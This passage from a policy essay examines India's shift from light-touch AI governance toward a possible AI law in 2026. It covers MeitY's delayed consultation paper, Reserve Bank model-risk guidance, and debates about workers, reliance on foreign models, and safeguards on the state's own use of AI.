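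Vaishnaw has not said why the government changed its mind, but an exchange in Parliament that summer had already shown one good reason. Manish Tewari, an MP, asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries and can therefore claim safe harbour. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, answered that it depended on the service, on what the AI system did and on which provision applied, according to Nadkarni. That answer may be legally accurate, but it doesn't help a company work out its duties to users.

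The Guidelines had recommended fixing this by updating how the law classifies platforms and dividing liability among the firms that build and use AI. MeitY amended the IT Rules in February without settling it. The government therefore began to move towards an AI law before it had properly tried existing law plus targeted amendments, the combination central to the light-touch approach.

The approach is working better in finance. In June 2026 the Reserve Bank gave the institutions it regulates until the end of the month to submit board-approved reviews of their exposure to cyberattacks using the most advanced AI. On 24 June it published draft guidance on managing model risk, which Nadkarni says expressly covers AI systems and models bought from outside suppliers. The guidance is broader than the bank's August 2024 draft on credit models, but nearly two years later it too is a draft, although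 the Reserve Bank is the regulator best equipped to act.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). The term means that the government wants to enforce some rules through technology, such as tools that verify where an image came from. The paper would cover safety, skills, inclusion and limits on harm, among other subjects (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). Deepfakes would be a major concern, and Vaishnaw called them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026).

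On 23 October he went further, saying that the risks of AI now justified a law and additional regulation, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He named banking, insurance and manufacturing as fast adopters of AI but set out no duties for them.

On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay in its consultation paper to advances in AI models. Mehra predicted this problem in 2023, when he argued that a comprehensive law would quickly become outdated. The models will have changed again by next year. Their progress is also a better excuse for delaying a statute than for delaying a consultation, because a consultation paper can ask questions that the ministry can't yet answer.

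Nobody outside the government can yet say whether the law would apply across sectors or require checks before release, or how it would fit with the IT Rules. Sharan is not known to have published a signed piece on the February amendments or the proposed law.

### Workers, foreign models and the state

Sumit Jain, director of the Centre for Competition Law and Economics, and Pragati Tiwari, who works in public policy, welcomed the government's change of direction in August 2026. They want India to abandon light-touch regulation, and they think a law should put protection for workers and resilience against foreign pressure ahead of innovation.

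Sharan's column treats the effect of AI on labour as part of "the key question" for India but proposes nothing about it. The Guidelines go further, proposing to train people for new work and apply existing laws, including employment law. This makes some sense, because rules on testing or labelling chatbots won't help call-centre staff who are replaced by one that works well. Notice periods, severance pay and unemployment support would help them, and these belong in labour law whatever caused the job loss.

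But this reply covers only redundancy. Software that hires, schedules or dismisses people can treat them unfairly while they are still in the labour market, and workers usually can't see how it reached its decision. A duty to tell workers about such software and explain its decisions would fit naturally in an AI law, though labour law could also include it. So far, the Guidelines leave this transparency voluntary.

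On foreign dependence, Jain and Tiwari point to American restrictions on advanced AI models. Sharan drew nearly the opposite conclusion from American power. He warned that tight control over data and cloud infrastructure would conflict with India's hopes of becoming a global processing hub, and he cited Europe, where the United States had just imposed visa bans on five people associated with regulating American technology companies. He concluded that "sovereignty pursued without regard to market realities" often has drawbacks.

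His example supports the other side equally well. If Washington is prepared to punish Europeans over technology rules, a country that relies on American models has a reason to want alternatives, but the example doesn't show that a law would supply them. Bal (2026), in *India's Global AI Vision Needs Reform at Home*, gives the better reply to Jain and Tiwari, although her Esya Centre shares people with Koan. She wants India to fix access to data, biased government purchasing and its policy on computing power, so that Indian start-ups can compete. An AI statute can require a bank to have a backup supplier, but it can't produce an Indian model or make a foreign company sell to India.

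In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) raises the objection that is hardest for supporters of light-touch regulation to answer. He wants a risk-based law that draws on the EU's design, avoids its mistakes, and holds the state to the same standard as business. He considers the law's content more important than whether it passes.

Sectoral regulators mostly supervise companies. If a police force uses facial recognition software and arrests the wrong man, no regulator oversees the police as the Reserve Bank oversees banks. Voluntary commitments are also poorly suited to a body that can arrest people. Existing law is weaker here than it could be, because India's data protection act lets the government exempt its own agencies. Official use of AI is growing, and Nadkarni reports that ministries have made about 762 suggestions for where they could apply it.

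Koan's staff gave the most useful reply in an unsigned 2024 article for ThePrint that attacked Europe's law. They wrote that the state's own use of AI "must be subject to stringent safeguards", and that values alone count for little when whoever deploys the system holds much more power than the people it affects. They suggested testing systems under controlled conditions before using them on citizens. One can therefore oppose a horizontal law for business and still want firm rules for the police and welfare offices.

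This goes some way towards Pattanaik's position, but the safeguards would need a legal basis, since a technical standard does not give a wrongly arrested man a legal claim. A short statute on official use could provide that basis without regulating start-ups. The government would have to bind itself, however, and the announced topics for the consultation paper give no sign that it plans to.
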